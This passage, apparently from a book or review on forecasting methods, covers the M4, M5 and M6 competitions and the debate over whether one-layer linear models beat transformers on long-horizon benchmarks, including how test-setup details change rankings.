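Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won the M4 competition. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018) explain in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, an article on Uber's website, that a network has too many weights to fit to one short series, but a network trained on thousands of series tends to give forecasts that are too similar. To solve this, Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, gives each series a few parameters of its own and trains one network on what remains.

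For a monthly series, exponential smoothing first calculates a level l(t) and a seasonal factor s(t):

l(t) = α y(t)/s(t) + (1 − α) l(t−1)

s(t+12) = β y(t)/l(t) + (1 − β) s(t)

Dividing a value by its seasonal factor gives a seasonally adjusted value, and the level moves a fraction α of the way towards it. For example, if the old level is 90, α is 0.3, December's factor is 1.2 and December's sales are 120, the adjusted value is 100 and the new level is 93. The second equation updates December's factor for the following year. Each series has its own α, β and twelve starting factors, which makes 14 parameters. The equations contain no trend, because the network forecasts it.

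The network's input is a window of recent values. Smyl divides each value by the latest level in the window and by its seasonal factor, then takes the logarithm. A shop that sells ten items a month and one that sells a million then give inputs of similar size, and a steady 1 percent rise looks the same in both. The usual alternative, rescaling each series to run from 0 to 1, would lose the growth rate, because a rise from 100 to 110 would look the same as one from 100 to 200.

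The network then outputs 18 numbers, one for each month ahead. The forecast reverses the preprocessing:

forecast = exp(output) × latest level × seasonal factor

If the latest level is 100, the output for June is 0.05 and June's factor is 0.9, the forecast is 1.051 × 100 × 0.9, or about 94.6. The network for monthly data has four LSTM layers, which take their earlier state from 1, 3, 6 and 12 months back. Smyl found that networks without recurrent state did noticeably worse, which is a point in favour of the kind of memory a Kalman filter has.

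Gradient descent adjusts the network's shared weights and each series' 14 parameters together to reduce the forecast error. Most forecasters would have removed the seasonal pattern first, with a method that is not tuned to reduce that error and is usually least accurate at the end of the series, where the forecast starts. Smyl had tried this on the monthly M3 series and failed to beat the classical methods.

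Smyl also added a penalty for a level that changes direction too often, because a jagged level left seasonal traces in the inputs and the network overfitted to them. He thinks he might not have won without this penalty. His forecasts also tended to be too high, so he used a loss that penalises overestimates slightly more than underestimates.

Smyl also trained the whole system six to nine times from different starting values and averaged the forecasts from the last four or five passes through the data in each run, so each final forecast was an average of roughly 24 to 45 forecasts. He doesn't report how the hybrid would have scored without this averaging, so we can't tell how much of its lead over Comb, which averages three forecasts, came from the network.

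The method did worse on the daily and weekly series. Smyl had concentrated on the yearly, quarterly and monthly ones, which determined most of the score. He later found that training had barely changed the smoothing constants. Tripling their learning rate brought the daily and weekly results up to the level of the best benchmarks. He also suspects that he overfitted the design of the monthly network to his validation data.

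### The runner-up's learned weights

Pablo Montero-Manso, George Athanasopoulos, Rob Hyndman and Thiyanga Talagala took second place with a weighted average of nine standard methods, including the naive and seasonal naive forecasts, Theta, ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a small neural network. (The number is eight in the University of Nicosia's summary.) A machine-learning model chose the weights for each series.

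To train this model, they hid the last stretch of the known data in each series, forecast it with all nine methods and recorded the errors. They also calculated 42 features of each series, such as its length and the strength of its trend and season. A set of decision trees then learned to turn these features into nine scores, p₁ to p₉, and the weight for method i was

wᵢ = exp(pᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Training lowered the weighted average of the nine methods' errors, so it gave more weight to the methods that had done well on similar series.

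This avoids the difficulty of estimating weights from one short series, because the trees learn from 100,000 series. For example, they can learn to give seasonal methods more weight when seasonality is strong, even if the series being forecast is too short to show this reliably. Any set of weights also gives a forecast between the lowest and highest of the nine, which limits the error that poor weights can cause.

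Learning the weights improved accuracy only slightly. Petropoulos and Ivan Svetunkov, who took sixth place, used the median of four statistical methods, with no training across series, and their OWA was only about 1 percent higher than the runner-up's. Smyl's was about 3 percent lower than theirs. The median's OWA was almost 6 percent lower than Comb's, so most of the improvement over the benchmarks in M4 did not require machine learning, although the four methods in the median were more elaborate than the three in Comb.

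### M4 as history

M4 partly supported Green and Armstrong's claim. The pure machine-learning entries did badly, but the two best entries were more complex than the benchmarks, and both had learned from many series at once. Pure networks did better in 2019, when Boris Oreshkin and co-authors introduced N-BEATS, a set of neural networks with no exponential smoothing. It reached an OWA of 0.795 on the same data, though Oreshkin's team had the advantage of working after the withheld values were public.

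The best M4 methods date from 2018 but are still competitive. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested pretrained models on 1,000 of the monthly series and found that four M4 entries beat all of them. Google's TimesFM-3 was level with the entries ranked fifth to seventh.

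## The M5 and M6 competitions: shop sales and stock returns

M4's 100,000 series came without dates, so entrants could not use a holiday or a price cut to explain a jump in sales. For M5, in 2020, Makridakis and his co-organisers used data from a single retailer, Walmart, and included the dates, prices and calendar. Pure machine-learning methods took the top places for the first time. For M6, in 2022, entrants forecast returns on stocks and funds, and most teams did no better than a forecast that uses no data.

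### Walmart's sales

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin from 2011 to 2016. There are 30,490 series, one for each product in each store. Adding these up by department, category, store and state gives 42,840 series at twelve levels, the highest being total sales across the ten stores. Teams forecast the next 28 days only for individual products in each store, and the organisers added up those forecasts to get the other levels.

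Besides past sales, teams received other data (covariates), namely weekly prices, a list of holidays and events such as the Super Bowl, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with federal food assistance.

Many items sell nothing on most days, so a forecast of zero would minimise their absolute error and leave the shelf empty. The organisers therefore used squared errors, scaled much as in MASE:

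RMSSE = √( mean of (y − ŷ)² over the 28 days / mean of (y(t) − y(t−1))² over the past )

The M5 organizers weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars and gave all twelve aggregation levels equal weight. The top nine levels contain only 154 series but account for three-quarters of the weight. As *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts* (2021) points out, the upper levels therefore largely determine the score.

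The best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks fitted exponential smoothing to each of the 30,490 item series and added up the forecasts. Its error score was 0.671, compared with 0.847 for the seasonal naive forecast and 0.969 for simple exponential smoothing, which has no weekly pattern. The two smoothing methods differed by only 2 percent on single items, but the better one's error was 54 percent lower on total sales.

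The difference comes from adding up sales across many items. Suppose 10,000 items each sell one unit a day, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of two units, and all sell 20 percent more on Saturdays. For one item, the Saturday effect is 0.2 units, a tenth of the standard deviation. For the total, the effect is 2,000 units and the standard deviation is only 2 × √10,000 = 200, so the effect is ten times as large.

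### Turning sales into a table

Most of the leading teams whose methods are known used LightGBM, a free program for gradient-boosted trees. The program has no notion of time, so the forecaster first turns the series into a table with one row per item per day. Three invented rows might look like this:

| Store | Weekday | Price | Event | Sales 28 days earlier | Average of the 7 days up to then | Sales to forecast |
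|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 2 | Saturday | $1.98 | none | 3 | 2.1 | 4 |
| Texas 2 | Sunday | $1.98 | NBA finals | 0 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Wisconsin 1 | Saturday | $4.50 | none | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The sales columns contain only sales from at least 28 days earlier because no newer figures exist when the forecaster predicts the last day. The alternative is a recursive model, which uses its own forecasts in place of the missing recent sales.

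A regression tree sorts the rows with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the price is below $2, and predicts one value for each resulting group. Boosting fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on, adding a fraction of each new tree's output to the forecast. If the forecast so far is 3, the next tree predicts an error of 2 and the fraction is 0.1, the forecast becomes 3.2. Combining all the M5 items produces up to 59 million rows, so the trees can learn the effect of a price cut from thousands of products.

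The window columns matter a great deal. In *Do We Really Need Deep Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Elsayed, Thyssens and colleagues, 2021), boosted trees that received a window of past values plus the latest covariates beat eight published deep networks across nine datasets. Trees that received only the current covariates had no information about the recent level of the series.

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea with little forecasting experience, won M5 with 220 LightGBM models. He trained separate models for each store, each category within a store and each department within a store, 110 in total, and built each in a recursive and a non-recursive version. The recursive models were more accurate on average in his validation tests but less stable, so he averaged the forecasts of all six models that covered each item, three of each kind.

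Matthias Anderer came second with trees that used prices and the calendar but no past sales. He scaled their forecasts to agree with those of N-BEATS, the neural network discussed with M4, at the five most aggregated levels. A tree predicts values like those it saw in training, so it can't extend a rising trend by itself. Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong came third by averaging the forecasts of 43 LSTM networks.

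### The winner's margin

Im scored 0.520, which is 22.4 percent below the exponential smoothing benchmark.

| What the forecast is for | Number of series | Smoothing benchmark | Winner | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| One state | 3 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 40% |
| One store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| One department in one store | 70 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
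| One product, all stores | 3,049 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| One product in one store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |

About 94 percent of Im's lead came from the 154 series on the top nine levels. A shop manager deciding how much of a product to reorder would have noticed little difference between Im's forecasts and the benchmark's.

Of the 5,507 teams, 92.5 percent failed to beat the benchmark, and more than half failed to beat the naive forecast. These shares exaggerate the difficulty, because 2,939 teams submitted nothing after the practice phase. Even if all 415 teams that beat the benchmark were among the other 2,568, about 84 percent of that group failed to beat it.

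### Covariates and pooling

The benchmark used no covariates and fitted each series separately, while the winners' models used covariates, learned across series and averaged many models. Other benchmarks help to separate these effects. In one, the organisers gave exponential smoothing of total sales two extra variables: the number of states allowing food-assistance purchases that day, and whether there was a special event. This cut the error for total sales from 0.470 to 0.350. The same variables cut the error of an ARIMA model from 0.615 to 0.374. Part of Im's lead for total sales is due to information that the main benchmark lacked. His error is 43 percent lower than that of exponential smoothing with the extra variables, and 53 percent lower than that of the main benchmark.

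Neither variable improved the forecasts for single items, but this was a poor test of covariates at that level. Both methods forecast the total and divided it among the items in fixed proportions, so they could not respond to the price of one item.

Pooling the series was not enough without such information. The organisers trained a neural network and a random forest (an average of many separate trees) on all items together, using the last 14 days of sales and two summary statistics but no calendar. The network scored 0.961 and the forest 1.065, both far worse than exponential smoothing, and the pooled forest did worse than forests fitted to each series separately. This is only weak evidence against pooling in general, because the organisers sampled only three windows from each series.

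Makridakis and colleagues write that the 50 best entries all used machine learning, but they could obtain descriptions of only 17. One of these, the 16th-ranked entry, chose between LightGBM and a Kalman filter for each item and beat the benchmark by 17.8 percent.

### Later tests on retail sales

The 3 percent lead for single items comes from one 28-day test. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) compared exponential smoothing with an ensemble of LightGBM models on Walmart sales over 13 separate periods. Exponential smoothing was 0.57 percent more accurate and needed far less computing. It used a different software package from the M5 benchmark, which may account for some of the change. For single items, the two methods are so close that the choice of test month or software can reverse their order.

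A state-space model also did well in a parallel contest on forecast distributions, which Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) report in *The M5 uncertainty competition*. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) describes the entry, which used the single-error form of exponential smoothing. It came sixth of 909, scoring 0.162 against the winner's 0.154 (lower is better). It was the most accurate entry for single items.

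A plain average of five leading M5 entries beat the winner, Im, by only 2 percent, and the organisers chose the five after seeing the results. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) learned weights for the public submissions of 50 teams and had lower errors than standard ways of combining them. The method used the first 21 days of the test month to forecast the last seven, so it had information that no M5 entrant had.

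Retailers have still adopted tree-based models. *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale* (2023) describes an e-commerce firm whose main product forecasts come from a LightGBM model. M5 covered ten American stores, so it is harder to say how much another shop would gain. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) compares their sales patterns with those of other retailers but leaves out the covariates, which produced much of the gain.

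### Why one model can beat thousands

In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020), Montero-Manso and Hyndman show that one model for a whole group of series can produce the same forecasts as a local method, which fits a separate model to each series. The single model takes the whole past of a series as its input, so it can give different forecasts for different pasts. Two series with identical pasts would get the same forecast from the local method anyway. The result holds even if the series are not similar.

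The argument assumes that the function takes the whole past of a series as input. If the function uses only the last ten values, it must give the same forecast for any two series that share those values, even if their earlier values differ. Global models therefore need longer windows than local ones.

The second part of the argument concerns overfitting. Take K independent series with N effective observations each, and errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A local method chooses one of |H| possible functions for each series, and a global method chooses one of |J| functions for all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on new data exceeds the error on the training data by less than

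local: √( [ K log|H| + log(2/δ) ] / (2NK) )

global: √( [ log|J| + log(2/δ) ] / (2NK) )

The local method fits a separate model to each of the K series, so its complexity grows with the number of series and the extra data do not help. The global method fits one model to all the series, so its complexity is spread over all NK observations.

For example, with 1,000 series of 100 observations each and 64-bit parameters, local models with two parameters each have 2,000 parameters in total and a bound of about 0.67. A global model with 100 parameters has a bound of about 0.15, although it has fifty times as many parameters as each local model. Its bound would equal theirs if it had 2,000 parameters.

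The theory guarantees that a matching global function exists, but that function may be very complicated if the series have little in common. The bounds describe the worst case, so a method with a smaller bound can still forecast worse. The second part assumes independent series, but Walmart's items share stores, weekends and holidays, so their 30,490 series contain much less information than 30,490 independent ones would.

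Montero-Manso and Hyndman also tested the idea on standard collections of series, some of them very mixed. Plain linear regressions on past values, pooled over all series without seasonal adjustment, were competitive with local methods and used about a thousandth as many parameters. As an intermediate option, Montero-Manso and Hyndman suggest dividing the series into groups and training one model per group, which makes the method more flexible but leaves less data for each model. Im took this approach, with models for each store, category and department.

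### M6: ranking returns

Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, describe a contest with 50 large American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets such as shares or bonds. Teams made forecasts twelve times between March 2022 and early 2023, each covering the next four weeks. For each asset, they gave the probability that its return would fall in the lowest fifth of the 100, the second fifth, and so on. They could use any data, but they could not tune their methods to the answers because the returns had not happened yet.

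The ranked probability score for one asset is

RPS = (1/5) Σⱼ ( Q(j) − F(j) )²

where j runs from 1 to 5, F(j) is the forecast probability of fifth j or lower, and Q(j) is 1 if the asset ended there and 0 otherwise. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 0.2. It scores 0.24 on an asset that ends in the highest or lowest fifth, 0.12 in the next ones and 0.08 in the middle, so its average is always 0.16. A team that picked one fifth at random and gave it a probability of 1 would average 0.32.

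Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 38 (23.3 percent) beat 0.16, the score from using no information, and none by more than 2.5 percent. Only three beat it in all twelve rounds. The average team scored 0.179, which is 12 percent worse. Overconfidence was a large part of the problem. Even among the 38 better teams, events with a forecast probability above about 0.3 happened less often than forecast. Averaging the forecasts of every team that submitted its own gave a score below 0.16, because averaging pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle.

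Complex methods had no clear advantage here. Among the best fifth of forecasting teams, 14 described machine-learning methods and 12 described classical time-series methods. The descriptions were short and teams didn't have to share code, so a finer comparison is impossible.

Teams also chose a portfolio in each round, and the organisers scored it by its return divided by the standard deviation of that return. Forty-seven teams did better than equal holdings of all 100 assets, but only 11 of them also beat the forecasting benchmark. Across the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between forecasting and portfolio scores was 0.04. The ten best investors' returns did not follow from their forecasts, and the organisers suspect that luck played a part.

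### Signal and noise

The M6 organisers treat a correlation of 0.05 between forecasts and later returns as moderate skill, 0.1 as good and 0.15 as exceptional. A correlation of 0.1 means that the forecasts explain 0.1², or 1 percent, of the variation in returns, so even a good forecaster can lower the mean squared error by only about 1 percent.

Fitting a model can easily reduce accuracy by more than that. As with the windows for the Nile, estimating the weights adds error, and a model with ten weights needs about 1,000 independent observations before its benefit matches that error. One stock provides 13 four-week returns a year, so collecting that many would take 77 years. Pooling 100 assets helps less than it seems to, because their returns move together. A larger network could represent more patterns, but it would have to learn them from the same few observations.

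For Walmart's total sales, in contrast, Im's squared error was about 4 percent of the naive forecast's average squared error on past data. Weekends and holidays recur, and shoppers don't change their habits in response to forecasts. But if a pattern in stock prices became widely known, investors would trade on it until it had mostly disappeared, which is the reasoning behind the efficient market hypothesis.

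The size of price movements is easier to predict than their direction, because turbulent days tend to follow one another. A standard model for this, GARCH, updates the variance much as exponential smoothing updates a level, with an added pull toward a long-run average σ₀²:

σ²(t) = (1 − α − β) σ₀² + α e²(t−1) + β σ²(t−1)

Here e(t−1) is the previous day's surprise. The organisers used a variant of this model to forecast the risk of the teams' portfolios. For portfolios with an ordinary level of risk, the forecasts had almost no bias.

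A team could use this predictability to improve its ranking forecasts without knowing which way any price would move. A volatile stock is more likely than others to end in the highest or lowest fifth of the ranking. Suppose its true probabilities for the five fifths are 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.3. The benchmark then has an expected score of 0.188 on this stock and a perfect forecast scores 0.183. The improvement is just under 3 percent, about the size of the best M6 gains, but the forecast gives an investor no reason to buy or sell the stock. This may partly explain the weak link between the two scores.

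Poor portfolio construction was another cause. When the organisers used their own risk model to choose holdings based on the forecasts of the ten best forecasting teams, the average ratio of return to risk rose from 0.23 to 0.87. However, they picked those teams with hindsight, so a forecaster starting in March 2022 could not have known whose forecasts to use.

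## One-layer linear models against transformers on long horizons

M5 entrants forecast shop sales 28 days ahead, while machine-learning researchers were training transformers to forecast up to 720 steps ahead and reporting lower errors with each new design. In 2022 Ailing Zeng and co-authors compared five of these transformers with models that were little more than one matrix multiplication, and the simple models had lower errors. A better transformer followed within months. In later re-runs, the ranking depended heavily on the test setup.

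### The benchmarks

Nearly all the papers in this dispute use the same public datasets. Four of these datasets record electricity transformer temperature (ETT), the temperature of devices that change the voltage in a power grid.

| Dataset | What it records | Series | Interval | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Customers' consumption | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 |
| Traffic | Occupancy of San Francisco freeways | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 |
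| Weather | Temperature, humidity and similar, in Germany | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 |
| Exchange | Exchange rates | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 |
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Oil temperature and load of two transformers | 7 each | 1 hour | 17,420 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same two transformers | 7 each | 15 minutes | 69,680 |

Researchers subtract each series' training mean and divide by its training standard deviation. On this scale, always forecasting the mean gives an MSE of about 1 if the series does not drift. Models forecast 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps ahead from every starting point in the last fifth of the data.

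The longest horizon is a month for the hourly data, five days for the weather data and about two years for exchange rates. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built a newer benchmark, object to using the same horizons for everything, because how far ahead a forecast is useful depends on the application. They also criticise the older collections for including series with extreme outliers or many missing values.

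### A matrix that maps the window to the horizon

The model tested by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, is

ŷ = W x

where x holds the last L values of one series, ŷ holds the forecasts for the next H steps, and W is a matrix with H rows and L columns. Each row is a regression on the window, like those that can stand in for a Kalman filter, with a separate set of weights for each step ahead. All the series in a dataset share W, but the forecast for one series never uses the values of another.

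Zeng and colleagues suspected that much of the transformers' reported lead came from forecasting the whole horizon at once. The rival methods in earlier papers fed their own forecasts back as inputs, so their errors accumulated. A matrix that outputs all H steps directly also avoids this accumulation, without attention.

They also tried two variants. DLinear first splits the window into a trend, which is a moving average over 25 steps, and a remainder, and gives each its own matrix:

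ŷ = W₁ (x − M x) + W₂ M x

M is the matrix that computes the moving average. NLinear subtracts the last value from the whole window, applies W, and adds the last value back to every forecast.

The table below gives the MSE at horizon 96. Informer (2021) and FEDformer (2022) are transformers, and FEDformer was usually the strongest of the five tested. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the previous day. Its results come from *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026), and the rest come from Zeng and colleagues.

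| Dataset | Last value repeated | Seasonal naive | Informer | FEDformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.588 | 0.321 | 0.274 | 0.193 | 0.140 |
| Traffic | 2.723 | 1.217 | 0.719 | 0.587 | 0.410 |
| Weather | 0.259 | 0.317 | 0.300 | 0.217 | 0.176 |
| ETTh1 | 1.295 | 0.512 | 0.865 | 0.376 | 0.375 |
| ETTh2 | 0.432 | 0.391 | 3.755 | 0.346 | 0.289 |
| Exchange | 0.081 | none | 0.847 | 0.148 | 0.081 |

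On all eight datasets and at every horizon, the best linear model had a lower MSE than the best transformer, by 0.8 to 46 percent. This comparison slightly favours the linear models because it picks the best of three variants by test error. On ETTh2 at horizon 720, DLinear's MSE was 0.605, worse than FEDformer's 0.463, while NLinear's was 0.394.

The only untrained baseline in Zeng and colleagues' comparison repeated the last value, which is a very weak forecast for data with a daily cycle. Three of the five transformers did worse on both ETTh1 and ETTh2 than the seasonal naive forecast, which has no parameters. Readers could not see this in papers that left out the seasonal naive baseline.

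### Shuffled inputs and longer windows

Attention on its own ignores the order of its inputs, so transformers add a code for each position. Zeng and colleagues tested how much the models use this order by randomly shuffling the values in the input window. On exchange rates, the linear model's error rose by 27 percent, while the errors of FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer hardly changed. The most recent exchange rate is the most informative one, so a network whose error hardly changes when that value is moved has not learned to rely on it.

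The result on ETTh1 was less damaging to the transformers, because two of them did depend on the order of the input. Shuffling it raised FEDformer's error by 73 percent and Autoformer's by 57 percent, compared with 81 percent for the linear model. Informer's error changed by only 2 percent.

"Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?" also reports a test that simplified Informer step by step. Its MSE on ETTh1 at horizon 96 fell from 0.865 to 0.613 when a linear layer replaced attention, to 0.454 when only the embedding and linear layers remained, and to 0.400 when only a single linear layer was left.

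Zeng and colleagues then varied the input window from 24 to 720 steps. As the window grew, the linear models' errors fell substantially on most datasets, while most of the transformers' errors stayed level, fluctuated or rose. They concluded that the transformers were fitting noise in the longer inputs, so their main comparison used 336 steps for the linear models and 96 for the transformers.

With 96 input steps, the plain linear model's MSE on ETTh1 was 0.400 to 0.515 across the four horizons, and FEDformer beat it at all of them with 0.376 to 0.506. The linear model's advantage on this dataset therefore came from its longer input window, which it could use with little computation and FEDformer could not use well.

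### Exchange rates

Exchange rates are close to a random walk, so the naive forecast is hard to beat. Repeating the last value gave an MSE of 0.081 at horizon 96, the same as DLinear's and about 45 percent below FEDformer's. At horizon 720, DLinear's reported MSE was 0.643 against the naive forecast's 0.823, but Toner and Darlow (2024) got 0.929 when they trained the same model for *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*. Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted a full linear map by least squares with a small penalty on large weights, and it did worse than the naive forecast at both horizons they tried (0.084 against 0.081, and 0.916 against 0.810).

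The dataset is hardly long enough to settle such differences at long horizons. Its last fifth covers about 1,518 days, which gives 799 forecasts of 720 days, but these overlap so much that only two cover separate periods.

### Why a linear map suits periodic data

Suppose a series is a smooth wave that repeats every p steps, and let ω = 2π/p. Whatever the wave's height and timing, its value h steps ahead is

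y(t+h) = [ sin(ω(h+1)) / sin ω ] y(t) − [ sin(ωh) / sin ω ] y(t−1)

The weights depend only on the period and the horizon, so 321 customers can share a single matrix W, even if one is a household that uses the most power at 7 a.m. and another is an office that uses the most at 2 p.m.

A daily pattern of any shape is even simpler to forecast, because the model can copy the same hour from an earlier day. A 336-hour window holds 14 days, and if the days differ only by measurement noise, averaging the same hour over all of them gives an MSE 46 percent lower than copying a single day. The matrix can also shift the whole pattern up or down to match recent values. When Zeng and colleagues plotted the trained weights for Traffic, they found stripes spaced a day and a week apart.

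Ait Yahia and colleagues measured how much of the linear model's skill comes from daily repetition. They arranged a window of 720 hours as 30 days of 24 hours and used one 30 × 30 matrix to forecast each hour of the day from the same hour on earlier days. This cut the number of weights from 518,400 to 900. At horizon 720, the small matrix had an error of 0.206 on Electricity, against 0.203 for the full matrix, and 0.451 on Traffic, against 0.449. On ETTh1 the small matrix was slightly better (0.426 against 0.434), probably because the full one has too many weights for a year of training data.

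The restriction increased the error more on finely sampled data. At horizon 96 on ETTm2, folding the window into half-day blocks raised the error from 0.162 to 0.198, because recent 15-minute readings contain information that readings from the same time on earlier days do not.

### What a linear map cannot represent

A linear map's forecast changes in proportion to its input, so the model cannot give less weight to an implausibly large reading. It also handles sudden shifts badly, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. The fixed-gain Kalman filter has a similar problem with the 1899 shift in the Nile data.

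The linear model also uses the same weights on every day of the week. With a 96-hour window, a forecast made on Friday night must predict a quiet Saturday, but the previous Saturday lies outside the window. A nonlinear network might identify Friday from the shape of the preceding days, but the linear model needs a window of at least 168 hours so that it can copy the previous week's values.

*Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting*, a 2023 analysis of linear mapping, found that linear models generally struggle with signals that have no period and with datasets whose series have different periods. The formula above explains the second difficulty, because the weights depend on the period and one short row of weights cannot be right for two periods at once.

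The model is also restricted because it applies the same W to each series separately. A traffic jam may reach one sensor an hour before another, but a model that forecasts each sensor only from its own past can't use the first sensor's readings to forecast the second. A linear map that takes all the sensors as input could, but for the Traffic dataset it would need 862 times as many weights for each forecast.

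### PatchTST

Nie, Nguyen and colleagues replied in November 2022 with *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, which presented PatchTST, a transformer whose tokens are short stretches of the series instead of single values. Each patch covers 16 steps, and a new one starts every 8 steps, so a window of 336 steps becomes 42 tokens and attention needs only a 64th of the comparisons. Training on Traffic took 464 seconds instead of 10,040. PatchTST also processes each series separately with shared weights, as the linear models do.

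Nie and colleagues report that PatchTST's MSE was 20.2 percent lower than that of the best earlier transformers with a 336-step window and 21.0 percent lower with a 512-step window. They re-ran three of the earlier transformers with six window lengths and kept the best result for each task. PatchTST's lead over the linear models was smaller. The next table shows the MSE averaged over the four horizons. The figures for the first three models come from Zeng and colleagues, and those for PatchTST from Nie and colleagues. FEDformer had a 96-step window, and the other models had a 336-step window.

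| Dataset | FEDformer | DLinear | NLinear | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.214 | 0.166 | 0.169 | 0.162 |
| Traffic | 0.610 | 0.434 | 0.433 | 0.396 |
| Weather | 0.309 | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.230 |
| ETTh1 | 0.440 | 0.423 | 0.413 | 0.417 |
| ETTh2 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.343 | 0.331 |
| ETTm1 | 0.448 | 0.357 | 0.366 | 0.352 |
| ETTm2 | 0.305 | 0.267 | 0.258 | 0.258 |

Nie and colleagues compared PatchTST with only one linear model, DLinear, which it beat by 23 percent on ETTh2. Its lead over NLinear on that dataset is under 4 percent. NLinear ties with PatchTST on ETTm2 and is slightly ahead on ETTh1. PatchTST's clear advantages over both linear models are on Traffic (between 8 and 9 percent) and Weather (7 percent).

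PatchTST's ablation tests suggest that processing each series separately mattered more than using patches. On Traffic at horizon 96, the full model had an error of 0.367. Without patches the error was 0.397, and without separate processing it was 0.595, worse than FEDformer's 0.576. Much of the improvement over earlier transformers therefore came from a design choice that the linear models already shared.

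The longer window also mattered. With 96 steps, PatchTST's MSE on that task was 0.477, well above DLinear's 0.410 with 336. PatchTST's error fell to 0.401 with 192 steps, the first of these windows to include the same hour a week earlier, and hardly changed between 336 and 720. Unlike the older transformers, PatchTST generally improved as its window grew, which addresses one of Zeng and colleagues' main criticisms, but the longest window was not always best on small datasets.

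### One regression under several names

Researchers went on to publish more linear models, each with its own preprocessing. Toner and Darlow showed that several of them are almost the same model. For DLinear, the proof is one line of algebra:

W₁ (x − M x) + W₂ M x = (W₁ − W₁ M + W₂ M) x

The bracket is a single matrix that can equal any matrix, so separating the trend doubles the number of weights without letting the model represent anything plain regression cannot. FITS, which works on the frequencies in the window, also reduces to ordinary regression if it keeps all the frequencies and the window is at least about as long as the horizon.

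On ETTh2 at horizon 720, normalising the window cut the error of a least-squares fit from 0.900 to 0.380. NLinear normalises by subtracting the last value, which forces each row of the combined matrix to sum to 1. If every value in the window rises by 5, every forecast therefore rises by 5 as well. The weights of exponential smoothing also sum to 1. Without this constraint, a linear model can pull forecasts back toward the level of the training period.

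The best weights for a one-layer linear model can be computed directly, as in any least-squares regression, without gradient descent or a learning rate. Toner and Darlow found that this closed-form solution beat the versions trained by gradient descent in 23 of 32 combinations of dataset and horizon, though many of the differences were tiny. On Electricity at horizon 96, for example, the fitted and trained models all scored 0.133 or 0.134. Papers that rank variants of the linear model are therefore mostly comparing training procedures.

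### How test details change the ranking

Code inherited from Informer processed test forecasts in batches and discarded the last batch if it was incomplete, so the test set depended on the batch size. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) notes that this can distort the errors. On ETTh1, the four test months give 2,161 forecasts at horizon 720. A batch size of 32 discards 17 of them, and a batch size of 128 discards 113, or 5 percent. The discarded forecasts are always the latest ones. If their squared errors were twice as large as the rest, discarding 5 percent of the forecasts would lower the reported MSE by 5 percent, more than the difference between the best and worst of DLinear, NLinear and PatchTST on this dataset.

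Ait Yahia and colleagues checked 16 official code repositories in September 2026. Six still discarded the last batch in a way that could lose forecasts, including one that predates the first reports of the problem. xPatch, another of the six, kept the setting to match published baselines, and its developers pointed readers to separate results without it.

The length of the input window can strongly affect how linear models compare with transformers. SparseTSF is a linear model with fewer than a thousand weights. With a 96-step window, its average MSE on Traffic is 0.635, which is 30 percent higher than PatchTST's 0.488. With 720 steps, it is 0.405, less than 3 percent higher than PatchTST's 0.395. These figures come from separate papers, and the SparseTSF runs discarded the last batch, but that is unlikely to explain so large a change. A 96-step window remains common, and the comparison in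 *Numerion* (2025) uses it for every horizon. Giving every model a very long window is not neutral either, because CycleNet, a linear model with a stored daily cycle, did best on ETTh1 with 336 steps. *Hyperparameter Tuning MLPs for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2024) recommends tuning the window length along with the other settings.

Small differences between papers can also come from chance or differences in training. FEDformer's published MSE on Weather at horizon 96 is 0.217, but Nie and colleagues got 0.238 even after choosing the best of six windows. This 10 percent gap is larger than PatchTST's lead over the linear models on every dataset except ETTh2, where the comparison depends on the choice of variant.

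No model has consistently come first in broader comparisons. *TSPP* (2023), a benchmarking tool, found no model that was best on all its datasets. In 2024, Xiangfei Qiu and co-authors released TFB, a benchmark that re-tests published models under one protocol and includes the last test batch in its scores. Lorenzo Brigato and co-authors argued in 2025 that long-horizon forecasting has "no champions". In their re-runs, changing the datasets, tuning or evaluation was enough to change which model came first.

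### The dispute in 2026

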